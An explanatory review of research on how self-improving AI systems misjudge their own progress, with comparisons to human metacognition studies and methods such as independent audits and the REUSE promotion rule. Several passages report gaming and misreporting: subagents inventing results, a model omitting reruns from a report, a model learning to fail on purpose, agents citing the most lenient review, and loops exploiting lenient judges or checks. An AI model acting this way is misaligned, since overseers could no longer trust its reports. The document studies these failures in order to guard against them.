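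The agents used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 worth of model use and separate GPU credits. They did all the engineering themselves, except for one software bug that the researchers had to fix. They searched the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. But the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. They objected to poorly chosen data, conclusions that did not follow from the evidence and impenetrable writing, though they found a few minor results interesting.

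The agents' own assessments were too generous, though not wildly wrong. Each agent could send its draft to a subagent, a separate copy of itself that saw only the finished paper and a review form. Over fifteen rounds of revision, the subagents never recommended acceptance, but they mostly gave "Weak Reject" to work that the experts rejected outright. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that harsher reviews might have led the agents to change their approach instead of making small revisions. Both papers were poor, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have been right both times, and the experiment cannot show whether the AI reviewers could tell good research from bad.

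The reviews identified many of the same faults as the experts did, but mixed them with minor complaints, and the agents gave serious and minor points similar weight. The agents responded to fundamental criticism by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They also had access to three outside AI reviewing tools, one of which was much more lenient than the others and recommended accepting early drafts. Both agents gave that recommendation too much weight and cited it in their final reports. Picking the most favorable of several reviews inflates an assessment in the same way as picking the best of several scores.

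Noise also led the agents to reject ideas that might have worked. They tested their most ambitious ideas in small experiments and dropped them when the results were poor. If an idea would gain 2 points and the experiment has a standard error of 4, the idea has a 31% chance of appearing to do harm. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The agent working on tables ruled out six approaches within 14 hours and then argued from these failures that no detector of the required kind could exist. Viet Nguyen, the author who reviewed that paper, called the argument "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy".

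Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking in the logs. Subagents misrepresented or invented results five times, but the main agent, which had instructions to check their work, caught every case. When the researchers repeated the experiment on tables with GPT-5.6 Sol, it recorded its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative finding. The same model left its reruns out of its InnovationEval report. The model may have behaved differently because InnovationEval set a numerical target that reruns could help to reach, while a reviewer who reads a paper is harder to satisfy by luck. But the two experiments also used different instructions and tools, so comparing them cannot isolate the cause.

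The study is small, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and had already answered the questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the lead researchers are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. They have released the reviews and, for the paper that is now public, the agent's work and logs, so others can check their judgement.

A smaller episode in the same study is closer to self-improvement. After pilot runs went badly, the researchers asked Claude Fable 5 to revise the agents' harness to prevent further failures. It made broad changes based on a single run and added and removed rules, but did not fix the underlying problems. A change may appear to work in one run purely by chance, and a system that rewrote its own harness this way could not tell whether the change had helped.

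### Correct answers without new evidence

Even a rise in correct answers can be misleading about what a system has learned. *AstronautBench* (Yu and Tian, 2026) tested agents in Outer Wilds, a video game in which the player explores a small solar system. About every 22 minutes, the sun explodes and the world resets. The agents' models stayed fixed, so the agents could improve only through what they stored in memory.

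After each of eight loops, the agent answered 164 questions about the game's world or replied that it lacked the evidence. For each answer, it had to cite the recorded frames and the location where it had learned the fact. Two judges, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon, decided whether the answer was correct and whether the cited evidence supported it. These are the results for an agent that used GPT-6.1 Sol:

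| Measure | After loop 1 | After loop 8 | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Correct answers | 24 | 44 | +20 |
| Correct and supported, GPT judge | 18 | 26 | +8 |
| Correct and supported, Gemini judge | 19 | 30 | +11 |

After the last loop, 44 of the agent's 48 answers about the game were correct, but it was less reliable about how it knew them. At most about half of the increase in correct answers came with an increase in supported ones. Yu and Tian also calculate a score that subtracts a point for each correct answer without support. On a scale from −100 to 100, this score fell from 7.3 to 4.9 with the GPT judge but rose from 8.5 to 9.8 with the Gemini judge, so whether the agent improved on this measure depends on the judge.

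From the fourth loop onwards, 21 answers became correct, but 12 of them cited only evidence from earlier loops. The agent may have made better use of that evidence, which would be a real improvement. Chance may also have played a part, because correct answers turned wrong or blank at least 15 times during the run.

The underlying model may also have learned some of the answers in its original training. Yu and Tian mention a separate experiment in which agents had to explore a place to answer questions about it. An agent that never reached its target still answered 45.5% of the questions correctly, about the same share as without any images. Requiring evidence reduces this problem but does not remove it, because an agent can answer from its training and then find frames that support the answer.

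These results come from a single run, and nobody has compared the AI judges with human ones. The AI judges may sometimes have been too strict, since they did not know what everything in the game looks like and could reject frames that showed the right object but not its name.

The agent uncovered nine of the game's "rumor facts", clues that the game records automatically, by the end of the third loop and none afterwards. Over those later loops, its memory grew from 618 records to 1,046, and the number of places it had reached rose from 44 to 57. If it had judged its progress by the size of its memory, it would have reported steady improvement long after it stopped finding clues. The experiment could not show whether it stopped finding them because of poor planning, unreliable control of the character or lack of time.

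## Which checks correct people's misjudgements, and what would they be for AI?

People rarely overcome an illusion about their own learning just because someone has explained it to them. They do better when they make the judgement under conditions closer to the later test, for instance after a delay or with the answer hidden. Each remedy has a plausible counterpart for AI systems, but researchers have tested only some of the counterparts:

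| Remedy for people | Closest AI procedure | Evidence for the AI procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Judge after a delay | Test a change again after further changes or training | Mostly an inference |
| Judge with the answer hidden | Solve the task again in a fresh context and compare | Indirect |
| Test yourself before stopping | Try the new version on fresh tasks | Good where a program can check the results |
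| Compare the answer with a standard | Mark against a reference or a list of criteria | Mixed, because models still favour their own work |
| Record a prediction and score it later | Forecast a change's effect before running it | Tested for tasks, an inference for changes to the system |
| Get feedback from someone else | Recalibrate each round using known answers | Tested on small models |

### Judging later, with the answer hidden

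Nelson and Dunlosky reported in 1991 that people predict their recall much more accurately if they wait a short while after studying. Rhodes and Tauber (2011) combined the results of later experiments and found an average correlation between predictions and recall of 0.77 after a delay and 0.42 without one, according to Hughes, Taylor and Thomas (2018) in *Study techniques differentially influence the delayed judgment-of-learning accuracy of adolescent children*. Fraundorf, Caddick and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians' medical expertise*, give 0.75 for the delayed predictions.

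The correlation is Goodman and Kruskal's gamma, a measure of discrimination. Take every pairing of an item the person recalled with one they forgot, leaving out those with equal predictions. If the recalled item had the higher prediction in $C$ pairings and the lower one in $D$, then:

$$\gamma = \frac{C-D}{C+D}$$

A gamma of 0.77 means the recalled item had the higher prediction in almost nine out of ten pairings, and 0.42 means about seven out of ten. Gamma ignores ties, whereas AUROC counts them as one half. A judge that gives nearly every item the same rating can have a high gamma and an AUROC close to chance, so the human figures are not directly comparable with those for AI models.

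Dunlosky and Nelson (1994), in *Does the Sensitivity of Judgments of Learning...*, had 36 students study 60 pairs of unrelated words. The students either formed a mental image linking the two words or repeated the pair aloud. They predicted their recall of each pair either at once or at least 30 seconds later, with only the first word in view. Gamma averaged 0.18 for the immediate predictions and 0.83 for the delayed ones. These are the results for the pairs they repeated aloud:

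| Predicted chance of recall | Actual recall, immediate predictions | Actual recall, delayed predictions |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 12% | 3% |
| 20% | 14% | 13% |
| 40% | 20% | 34% |
| 60% | 32% | 62% |
| 80% | 38% | 67% |

Students recalled a pair 96% of the time when they were completely sure of it after the delay, but less than half the time when they were completely sure of it straight after studying.

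Dunlosky and Nelson attribute the difference to which memory people draw on when they judge. Someone who has just read "ocean–tree" still has "tree" in short-term memory, so recalling it easily is little evidence that they will remember it in the test ten minutes later. After 30 seconds of other material, they have to retrieve the word from long-term memory, as they will in the test. Hiding the answer matters for the same reason. In a 1992 experiment by the same researchers, waiting made all 45 participants' judgements more accurate when they saw only the first word, but made little or no difference when they saw both.

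A delay can also help people compare methods of study. In a second experiment, 56 students saw some pairs twice in a row and others twice with eight other presentations in between. Spacing raised recall from 42% to 52%. The students' immediate ratings were the same for both kinds of pair, but their delayed ratings were slightly higher for the spaced ones. That difference was barely statistically reliable, and the usual test of whether the delay changed the effect of spacing on the ratings found no reliable change. This result is therefore much weaker than the improvement in gamma.

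Delay does not remove every illusion, either. Luna, Martín-Luengo and Albuquerque (2018), in *Do delayed judgements of learning reduce metamemory illusions?*, combined 28 experiments on type size. Waiting reduced but did not eliminate the effect of large type on people's predictions, and it did not reliably change which words they chose to restudy. The effect may have shrunk simply because people had forgotten how large some of the words were. The benefit of delay is also less clear for longer texts than for word pairs. In the experiment by Thiede and colleagues, students had to produce keywords from memory after the delay, which gave them something to judge by.

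### When the judgement changes the result

A delayed prediction may be accurate partly because making it affects what people remember. Spellman, Bloomfield and Bjork (2014), in *Measuring Memory and Metamemory*, point out that most participants in one of the original experiments reported silently trying to recall the answer. Successful recall is also practice, so a student who recalls "tree" strengthens the memory as well as giving the pair a high rating. A student who fails to recall it gives a low rating and gets no such benefit. Both predictions then appear accurate on the test.

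Practice probably doesn't fully explain why delayed predictions are more accurate. In Dunlosky and Nelson's first experiment, recall was seven points higher for pairs with delayed predictions, but their two earlier studies had found no advantage. Later researchers also improved people's accuracy without a long delay by giving them a demanding task between study and judgement, which fits the idea that short-term memory has to clear before people can judge well.

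Asking for immediate predictions can change memory too, but researchers had not known when it helps, harms or makes no difference. *Do immediate judgments of learning alter memory performance?* examined this with 344 effect sizes from 175 experiments on 15,079 adults. The uncertainty complicates any test of a remedy that asks learners to judge themselves more often, because they may learn more even if their judgements are no better.

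Asking a language model how confident it is can influence what it does next, because the question and reply become part of the conversation, but the model learns nothing lasting if its parameters stay fixed. Developers can limit this influence by asking a separate copy of the model. Training on the replies has a larger effect. The small Qwen model trained by Tan and colleagues, for example, learned to fail on purpose because it could then be certain of the outcome. To detect such effects, developers need to compare the system's actual performance with that of a version trained without the self-assessment.

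### What would a delay mean for an AI system?

A language model's answer stays in its context, the text it is currently processing, until someone removes it, so waiting 30 seconds has no effect. The closest equivalent to letting short-term memory clear is to start a fresh context, and what that context contains matters.

Giving a fresh copy of the model only the finished answer hides how the first copy reached it, but leaves the answer in view. Copies that reviewed software repairs this way for Kaddour and colleagues were still badly overconfident. Presenting the answer as someone else's, as Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues did, lowers a model's confidence but may not help it spot mistakes.

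A closer match to the human remedy is to hide the first answer, have the model solve the problem again, and compare the two results. Agreement among a model's answers was a better guide than its stated confidence, and this finding indirectly supports the method. Solving the problem again can reveal occasional slips, but not mistakes that the model makes nearly every time. Training by majority vote reinforces those mistakes.

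A delay also lets developers find out whether an improvement lasts. Suppose the coding assistant's checklist raises its success rate from 50% to 58%. The assistant then makes ten more changes, some of which address the same weaknesses. When its developers test it again, it solves 66% of tasks with the checklist and 65% without it. The first measurement may have been accurate, but the checklist now adds only about one percentage point and still takes up space in every prompt.

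Such a retest needs many tasks. With 625 tasks for each version and independent errors, the one-point difference has a standard error of about 2.7 points, so the test could show that the checklist has lost much of its original value, but not whether it still has any. The Huxley-Gödel Machine uses a form of delayed judgement by rating an agent on how well its descendants do. Using a delay to decide whether to keep an individual change is an inference from the human research and from how changes interfered with each other in Wang and colleagues' experiments.

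### Testing before deciding to stop

People can learn from a test what they failed to notice while studying. Dunlosky and Nelson describe an experiment by Pressley, Levin and Ghatala (1984) in which adults learned foreign vocabulary both by repetition and by a technique that links each word to a familiar-sounding keyword. The keyword technique led to much better recall. But people who had tried both methods without taking a test were no more likely to choose the keyword technique than repetition, while those who had also taken a delayed test were more likely to choose it.

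Tests can also improve judgements about individual items. Hughes and colleagues had 85 children aged 11 and 12 read 16 word pairs. One group then read them again, another thought of a word that linked each pair, and a third tried to recall the second word of each pair before seeing the answer. Five minutes later, all the children saw the first word of each pair and predicted whether they would recognise the second on a multiple-choice test.

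The children who had tested themselves were better at predicting which answers they would recognise than those who had reread the pairs, whose predictions had a gamma correlation of only 0.16 with their results. The children who tested themselves also had the highest final scores, with 84% correct, against 75% for linking words and 61% for rereading. Yet the groups' average predictions did not differ reliably, so they did not reflect how much better self-testing had worked.

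The extra time spent on testing is an unlikely explanation for the children's results. Testing took about six seconds per pair and rereading took one, but the children who thought of linking words spent even longer, and their predictions had a gamma of only 0.06. Time is harder to rule out for the college students in the study, whose predictions benefited from linking words as well as from testing.

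An AI system tests itself when it attempts a task and something other than its own impression determines whether it succeeded. Coding assistants do this whenever they run their code. The copies that overestimated so many repairs in the study by Kaddour and colleagues could not run the tests, which probably explains some of their overconfidence. The evidence is weaker for research questions and other tasks where no program can decide what counts as success.

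The rule for stopping also matters. Many students put a flashcard away after three correct answers, and a system might similarly stop working on a skill after three successes in a row. If it succeeds with probability $p$ each time, the expected number of attempts before it gets $k$ successes in a row is:

$$\frac{1-p^k}{p^k(1-p)}$$

A system that solves half its tasks needs 14 attempts on average to get three successes in a row, so it will eventually reach that target if it keeps trying, even if it never improves. A better rule fixes the number of tasks in advance, such as requiring at least 18 successes on a single set of 20 new tasks. A system that solves half its tasks would pass that test about once in 5,000 times, while one that solves 90% would pass about two times in three. If the system could repeat the test until it passed, it would again eventually succeed without improving.

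### Comparing an answer with a standard

People often judge an explanation by whether it sounds right. A standard, such as a list of the points a good answer must contain, gives them something more specific to look for. This matters because some of Dunlosky and Rawson's students marked their own answers too generously and so stopped studying too soon.

In one study, 50 Australian family doctors rated how well they could explain terms used in evidence-based medicine. They then explained the terms to an interviewer who used a checklist and did not know their ratings. Their explanations rarely matched the ability they had claimed and never exceeded it, according to *Accuracy of Physician Self-assessment Compared With Observed Measures of Competence* (Davis, Mazmanian and colleagues, 2006). The study did not test whether seeing the checklist would have corrected the doctors' misjudgement.

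Confidence also needs to be stated in terms that can be checked against results. Fraundorf and colleagues point out that medical assessments often ask doctors whether they are "somewhat" or "very" confident. These words do not correspond to any particular rate of success, so nobody can tell from them whether a doctor is overconfident. The same problem arises when an AI system reports that a change is "likely helpful". It should state the expected gain in points, or the probability of a gain.

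The nearest procedure for an AI system is to mark its work against a reference answer or a list of criteria. But even when Pombal and colleagues used a precise criterion, whether code would pass a particular test, GPT-5 often judged that its own failing code would pass. A standard therefore does not prevent self-preference if the model also decides whether its work meets it. Running the test would have settled each case. Where no test can be run, developers can break a broad judgement into smaller factual ones, such as whether a report states how many runs produced its result, and check a sample of the model's answers.

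### Recording a prediction and scoring it

Learners may fail to benefit from a test result because they have forgotten what they expected. Pan and Rivers (2023) studied pretesting, in which people guess an answer before they see it. According to *Mending metacognitive illusions in JOLs*, showing people their test results did not make them more aware that pretesting had helped unless the researchers also prompted them to recall their predictions. Tullis and colleagues (2013) had more success with results alone, after telling people how many items they had recalled with each method.

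Both experiments asked people about methods as a whole. The same kind of feedback has worked less well when people predict their recall of one item at a time. This matters for a self-improving system because it has to judge particular changes as well as whether a kind of change tends to work.

The AI version would be a log in which the system forecasts the effect of each change before testing it. If the coding assistant forecasts an average gain of 5 points for 40 changes and the average measured gain is 1 point, its developers can subtract 4 points from later forecasts. This corrects the average but doesn't change the order of the forecasts. If the changes with the highest forecasts did no better than those with the lowest, developers could see from the log that the forecasts are useless for choosing between changes.

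The log has to include the rejected changes. In the earlier example, the best of 20 useless changes appeared to gain 3.7 points on average. If an assistant had forecast a gain of 4 points for each change and checked only the forecast for the one it kept, it would conclude that it forecasts very well. Across all 20 changes, the average measured gain would be close to zero.

Experiments with tasks suggest what such a log could achieve. Feedback made Claude Sonnet 3.5 more cautious about accepting contracts but no better at telling good ones from bad. Hathidara's agent learned more about which chores it tended to fail than about which attempts were going well. Similarly, a log of forecasts about changes may quickly correct general optimism but be slower to improve the choice between similar changes.

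### Why feedback and explanations often fail

The strongest evidence against relying on explanations comes from four experiments reported in *Mending metacognitive illusions in JOLs*. Participants studied 40 words, predicted their recall of each, and took a test. They did this three times, with new words each time. In three of the experiments, the words varied in type size, and the researchers told participants which words they would see again before the test.

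The first experiment had 156 participants in four groups. One group received no feedback. Another saw lists of the words they had recalled and forgotten, sorted by type size and number of study sessions. A third saw the same lists with their own predictions beside each word. The fourth saw the average results of earlier participants, with a note that many students overestimate the effect of type size and underestimate the effect of further study.

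None of the feedback reduced either illusion. The following figures for all four groups are values of partial eta squared, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much of the variation a factor accounts for once the other factors are set aside:

| Factor | Effect on predictions | Effect on recall |
|---|---:|---:|
| Large type | 0.33 | 0.04 |
| Second study session | 0.03 | 0.86 |

A second session was by far the more important factor for recall, yet it barely affected people's predictions. The second experiment compared type size with alternating capitals, and combining all the kinds of feedback did not help there either.

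In the third experiment, the researchers also explained the illusion, telling participants that large words may feel easier to learn but that this feeling is unreliable. Participants then gave somewhat more weight to the second study session, but still far too little. The improvement did not recur when the researchers repeated the procedure with 121 students.

The participants had mostly understood the feedback. In the last experiment, the researchers asked one feedback group about their results after each list, and between 72.5% and 87.5% correctly reported recalling more of the words they had studied twice. But even those who answered correctly did not change their predictions any more than participants without feedback. They had learned a general fact about their memory but did not apply it when they judged a particular word. The detailed feedback may also have been too much to keep in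 mind, and the researchers suggest trying simpler versions.

Repeated testing improved people's predictions more than feedback did. In the three experiments that included a second study session, the effect of type size on predictions shrank from one list to the next, whether or not people received feedback. Average overconfidence also disappeared. In the last experiment, it fell from 7 points on the first list to almost zero on the second, again with no difference between the groups.

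Earlier warnings also failed. Kornell and Bjork (2009) reminded people that further study would improve their memory, but they still underestimated its effect. Yan and colleagues (2016) told participants that mixing examples from different categories works better than grouping them by category, but the participants still preferred grouping. People may trust their own experience over general advice because they consider themselves the experts on their own minds. Warnings have worked in two studies that gave people detailed information tailored to each person, according to *Mending metacognitive illusions in JOLs*.

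Telling a language model to be careful is similar to warning a person, and the results have been similarly uneven. Telling GPT-5.2 Codex to look for bugs made it less confident in both good and bad repairs, and generic reminders to verify results helped agents less than changes aimed at specific failures. The causes may be quite different from those in people, since there is no evidence that a model ignores an instruction because its own experience feels more convincing.

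A teacher has to get students to apply a correction every time they make a judgement, but a developer can apply it to a model's output with a formula, without relying on the model to correct itself. Sumit and colleagues did this to correct a model's overconfidence, rescaling its confidence after each round of self-training. But if the model's accuracy might have changed, each round needs some questions with known answers, and this feedback from outside the system is hard to replace.

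### When can experts rely on their own judgement?

Doctors are a useful comparison because they are highly trained but still have to direct much of their own learning. In the United States, they choose courses to keep their licences, which assumes they know what they need to learn. Davis and colleagues searched 725 articles and found 17 studies that compared the self-assessments of doctors and similar professionals with an outside measure. Of the 20 comparisons, 13 found little, no or an inverse relationship, and seven found a positive one.

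In one of the failures of self-assessment, 62 hospital trainees rated how well they could evaluate a research article, and their ratings had a correlation of only 0.15 with their test scores. Palliative care specialists misjudged what they needed to learn. In another study, the doctors who thought they were better at detecting patients' hidden emotions were worse at it than their colleagues. Doctors with more training or experience did not seem to judge themselves more accurately.

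The positive results included trainees' ratings of their general performance just after an exercise, and doctors' ratings of how well they communicated with patients from other cultures. Patients of doctors with high ratings for cultural skills had about five times the odds of being satisfied, but the study had only 48 doctors and the plausible range was 1.6 to 17 times.

Davis and colleagues did not combine the 17 studies into a single estimate because they measured such different skills. Many of the studies had flaws, and most did not hide the doctors' self-ratings from their assessors. The review's finding that the least skilled doctors judged themselves worst may partly reflect the statistical effects that complicate the Dunning–Kruger research. The results are still a strong reason not to let experts certify their own competence.

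Fraundorf and colleagues report that people do better at a narrower task, recognising when a particular answer may be wrong. When experiments let people skip questions, they tended to skip the ones they would have answered incorrectly. A doctor who cannot accurately rate their overall skill may still notice that an unusual case requires a colleague's opinion or a literature search. Some researchers argue that doctors need this ability most in practice. Fraundorf and colleagues think rating overall skill is valuable too, because a doctor also has to decide whether they know enough about a subject to treat patients at all.

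Experience does not necessarily correct a doctor's overconfidence, because a misdiagnosed patient may recover anyway, go to another clinic or die without the doctor learning of the mistake. Similarly, a self-improving system that discards a good change gets no feedback on how well it would have worked. Developers could provide this feedback by occasionally testing a random sample of discarded changes, though the extra tests would take resources from new ideas. This proposal is an inference from the doctors' situation.

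The evidence on letting learners choose what to study is mixed. In laboratory studies, people learned more when they chose for themselves than when researchers divided their study time equally or by how hard the items are for most people. A meta-analysis of classroom studies found little or no benefit. Fraundorf and colleagues therefore leave open whether doctors would be better than an algorithm that used their past results at identifying the topics they need to study.

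For AI systems, the algorithm has a good chance of predicting performance better than the system itself does. Other models' average confidence predicted a model's successes at least as well as its own confidence did, and a formula using only the step number and output length sometimes outperformed a trained agent's forecasts. If the coding assistant has a reliable record of which tasks it has failed, its developers should use that record to choose the next weakness to work on, and treat the assistant's opinion as a suggestion of where else to test.

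## When is an outside check independent enough to rely on?

A measurement of the claimed improvement counts as an audit if it played no part in choosing the changes. Chen and colleagues, who calculated how many useless changes a self-improvement loop would accept, set two requirements for an audit. The process must never have used the audit's tasks to choose changes, versions or settings, and the audit's grader must not share the systematic errors of the judge that guided the process.

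An audit needs both independent tasks and independent marking, and it can have one without the other. If the system's own judge marks its work on fresh tasks, the marking is not independent. If a program runs the system's code on the same tasks for months, the marking may be sound, but the system may have adapted to those tasks.

### A second judge with the same blind spots

Suppose the coding assistant solves 50 of 100 tasks, and a model judge decides which changes it keeps. The judge passes all the correct solutions and 10 of the wrong ones. After several rounds the assistant still solves only half its tasks, but its wrong solutions now come with tidy comments and confident explanations, and the judge passes 30 of them. The developers want to confirm the gain, so they give fresh tasks to a judge from another company. That judge accepts 80% of the mistakes that fool the original judge and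 rejects the rest:

| Grader | Pass rate before | Pass rate after | Apparent gain |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original judge | 60% | 80% | +20 points |
| Judge from another company | 58% | 74% | +16 points |
| Judge that passes a random fifth of wrong solutions | 60% | 60% | 0 points |
| Program that runs the code | 50% | 50% | 0 points |

The outside judge confirms most of a gain that does not exist, and testing on more tasks would only make the false figure more precise. A judge that made random mistakes would correctly find no gain, although it would be as lenient as the original judge was at the start. An audit's grader can therefore make errors, as long as those errors do not increase as the process learns to exploit the original judge's errors.

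Chen and colleagues express this with a coefficient $\lambda$, which measures how strongly the audit's grader shares the original judge's bias. If $b(s)$ is that bias in favour of system $s$, the audit overstates the true gain on average by:

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[b(S_{\text{final}}) - b(s_0)\bigr]$$

Here $s_0$ is the initial system and $S_{\text{final}}$ the final one. In the example, the bias rises from 10 to 30 points and $\lambda$ is 0.8, so the audit overstates the gain by 16 points. Choosing a judge from another company does not guarantee a low $\lambda$. Developers can estimate $\lambda$ only by comparing the judge with a reference whose errors are unrelated to the bias, such as a program that runs the code, a panel of experts or a fixed set of labelled answers.

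This happened in the self-play study that Chen and colleagues cite. The model's own judge passed 72% of the model's answers at first and 94% later, while true accuracy stayed at 20% in all three runs. Judges from other model families and a strict panel of three judges also accepted many of the errors.

Removing a suspect grader from a panel can show how much the result depended on it. The Red Queen Gödel Machine, a system that develops its own graders as it improves, produced a proof-writing program that appeared to beat one designed by people. When the researchers removed the system's own grader from the panel, the evolved program scored 4.03 and the human-designed one scored 4.08.

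Automatic tests can also miss failures. In the robotics study that Chen and colleagues cite, the loop accepted a change only after it passed repeated trials, tests in new scenes and a held-out task. But the program that checked whether the robot had reached its target accepted any position within a fixed distance of it, so the robot learned to stop at that distance. After 123 rounds, the robot had never completed the target task.

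### How a test wears out

Overuse can make a test unreliable even when its grader is sound. Picking the highest of many scores favours changes that scored well by luck. Reusing the test adds another problem, because the system bases later changes on what earlier results revealed about the test.

Suppose a test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and a system that knows none of the answers submits 101 sheets of random guesses. It learns only whether each sheet scored above or below half. It reverses every answer on the sheets that scored below half, then answers each question by majority vote of all the sheets. The combined sheet will score about 60% on this test and 50% on any other. The luckiest single sheet would score only about 54%. The combined sheet does better because each result gives a little information about the correct answers, and the vote pools that information.

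*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "adaptive dependence" for cases where a change is designed using the same test that will evaluate it. Ordinary corrections for running many tests assume this hasn't happened, so they don't account for it.

Real systems rarely exploit a test so efficiently. Studies of ImageNet, a long-used image benchmark, and of the competition site Kaggle found less overfitting than the worst-case theory predicts. But some self-improvement loops improve much more on the tasks that guide their search than on other tasks. According to Chen and colleagues, a coding system called the Mendel Gödel Machine raised its accuracy from 50.8% to 93.2% on the 60 tasks that guided its search, but gained only 10.0 and 13.3 points on two other benchmarks. Adaptation to the 60 tasks may not explain the whole difference, because the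 other benchmarks may leave less room for improvement. In another study, the version with the highest score on the search tasks, 92.8, scored within a point of the original system on unfamiliar tasks.

Developers can keep a test useful for longer by revealing less about it. The reusable holdout, which Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2015, compares each score on the held-out data with the score on ordinary development data. If the two roughly agree, the system receives only the development score. If they differ noticeably, it receives the held-out score with random noise added. The Ladder, a method for running competition leaderboards, releases a new score only when an entry is significantly better than the best so far.

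### A promotion rule with an error budget

Revealing less is not enough by itself, since the system in the example needed only one yes-or-no verdict per sheet. REUSE, the rule that Sun and colleagues propose, also accounts for the information the verdicts reveal. In each round, it compares up to $K$ candidate changes with the current version on a fixed test and tells the system only which candidate, if any, it chose as the new version.

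The comparison uses only tasks where exactly one of the two versions succeeds. If the candidate succeeds on 40 of these tasks and the other version on 20, REUSE calculates the chance of getting at least 40 heads in 60 tosses of a fair coin, which is about 0.7%. For a single comparison planned in advance, that would be good evidence of improvement.

The harder part is allowing for adaptation. Because the system sees only promotion decisions, its next candidates can depend on the test only through the list of past decisions. For any particular list, the candidates would be the same whatever else the test contained, so the coin-toss calculation is valid. REUSE therefore divides its permitted error rate $\alpha$ among all the lists that could have occurred. In round $t$, after $p$ promotions, each candidate receives:

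$$\delta_{t,p} = \frac{\alpha}{t(t+1)\,(p+1)(p+2)\,\binom{t-1}{p}K^{p+1}}$$

The binomial coefficient counts the ways to place $p$ promotions in the earlier rounds. The power of $K$ counts the possible winners of each promotion and the candidates in the current round. The remaining terms keep the total within $\alpha$ however long the process runs. With probability at least $1-\alpha$, every change that REUSE promotes is a true improvement.

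With an $\alpha$ of 5% and eight candidates per round, the allowance is 0.0016 in round 1. By round 50, after three promotions, it is about $10^{-14}$. The required gain grows much more slowly, because it depends on the square root of a logarithm. If the two versions differ on 10% of tasks, the smallest gain that REUSE can reliably detect rises from 2.7 points to 5.7 on a test of 2,000 tasks, and from 1.2 points to 2.6 on a test of 10,000.

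Sun and colleagues tested the rule on a program that predicts types of forest cover. A small Qwen model proposed changes for 200 rounds, and 50,000 separate examples measured the true gains. These are the results with a test of 2,000 examples, over 30 runs of each rule:

| Rule for promoting changes | Final true gain | Promotions per run | False promotions, all runs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Highest of up to eight scores | 7.04 points | 13.0 | 75 |
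| 5% significance test for each candidate | 6.45 points | 6.4 | 4 |
| Error budget split evenly over all comparisons | 2.35 points | 1.3 | 0 |
| REUSE | 7.02 points | 3.2 | 0 |

Simply taking the highest score produced an equally large final gain, even though about 19% of its promotions were false, so false promotions did little lasting harm in this experiment. REUSE's advantage was that its developers could trust each promotion it recorded.

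The poor result of the even split shows the harm an overly strict test can do, but it is also puzzling. If REUSE tests eight candidates per round, its formula makes it stricter than the even split for every comparison after the first promotion, so looser thresholds cannot explain most of its advantage. The advantage may instead come from using development data to screen out weak candidates before the test, which the method allows. Enlarging the test to 10,000 examples removed most of the difference, with the even split reaching 6.90 points and REUSE 7.19.

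The guarantee also assumes that the test is a random sample of the tasks that matter and that the system learns nothing about the test except the promotion decisions. It applies only to what the grader measures, so a biased grader would still promote false gains. The experiment covered only one kind of classification problem, which is far simpler than a coding assistant's work.

### What published studies report

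To find out how often researchers use independent checks, Chen and colleagues searched for papers on recursive self-improvement posted up to 17 October 2026. They found 114 that ran and evaluated an improvement loop, of which 90 described their own systems as recursive self-improvement. They then compared what those 90 claimed with the evidence they reported:

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | Studies that report it |
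|---|---|---:|
| The final system is better | Tasks unused for any selection | 54 of 90 (60%) |
| Gains build up over rounds | Audits at several points in the run | 27 of 45 making the claim (60%) |
| The process works repeatedly | Two or more complete runs, each with an audit | 20 of 90 (22%) |
| The system got better at improving | Old and new improvers with the same start and budget | 4 of 26 making the claim (15%) |

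Another 27 studies evaluated their systems on tasks other than the development tasks, but 14 of them also used those tasks to make choices, such as which version to report. Only 19% ran a null control, in which the loop receives shuffled feedback or changes that cannot help. Any gain measured in a null control must be false, so it shows how much selection inflates the real result.

Repeated runs matter because one successful run may have been lucky. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran the same process three times, and it accepted seven, four and two changes. A reader who saw only the run with seven would have a poor idea of what to expect from the next one.

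The true rates of good practice are probably lower than the table suggests, because the AI assistant that did the first round of coding overrated how independent the evaluations were. A person who had not seen the assistant's answers coded a random sample of 30 studies. A third reader, who did not know which answers came from whom, settled the 177 disagreements between the person and the assistant, and sided with the person in 174. In the corrected sample, 45% of the studies on recursive self-improvement used tasks that had not been used for selection, and 14% audited repeated runs. The audit also records only what papers report, and it leaves out work that does not use the phrase "recursive self-improvement".

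In 24 of the 114 studies, the researchers' own experiments showed development gains that carried over only partly, or not at all, to an audit. This is not a failure rate, because most studies do not report scores in a form that would reveal such a gap. In one of the clearer cases, a system for reading electrocardiograms, the error rate on the feedback data fell from 39.6% to 21.3% over three rounds, while successive gains on seven outside benchmarks shrank from 13.1 points to 3.0 and then 0.4.

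### Did the system get better at improving?

Self-improvement is called recursive when the improver, the part of a system that proposes and makes changes, itself gets better. This is the hardest claim to test. If later rounds gain more than earlier ones, the improver may have got better, or the system may have reached a state from which improvement is easier.

In an example from Chen and colleagues, any improver gains 0.1 on average from state A and 0.8 from state B. If the old improver works on A and the new one on B, the new improver appears better by 0.7, even though the two are identical. Longer runs do not help if each improver always works on the same state, because nobody sees what the other improver would have done there. Matching states by score does not help either, since A and B could have the same score.

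Developers can run a swap test to check whether a new improver is better than the old one. They apply both improvers to the same starting system with the same budget, then audit the resulting systems. In a study of the MetaRSI system, the updated improver added 7.2 points, compared with 4.9 for the original. The result can depend on the underlying model. An earlier system, STOP, wrote an improver that outperformed the original with GPT-4 but not with GPT-3.5 or Mixtral.

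Seven of the 26 studies that claim a better improver compare a loop whose improver can change with one whose improver stays fixed. This shows whether allowing changes helped over the whole run, but not whether the changed improver is better, because the two loops pass through different states. Zhang and colleagues moved evolved agents to a new task, but this was not a strict swap test either, because they moved the part that performs the task along with the part that makes modifications.

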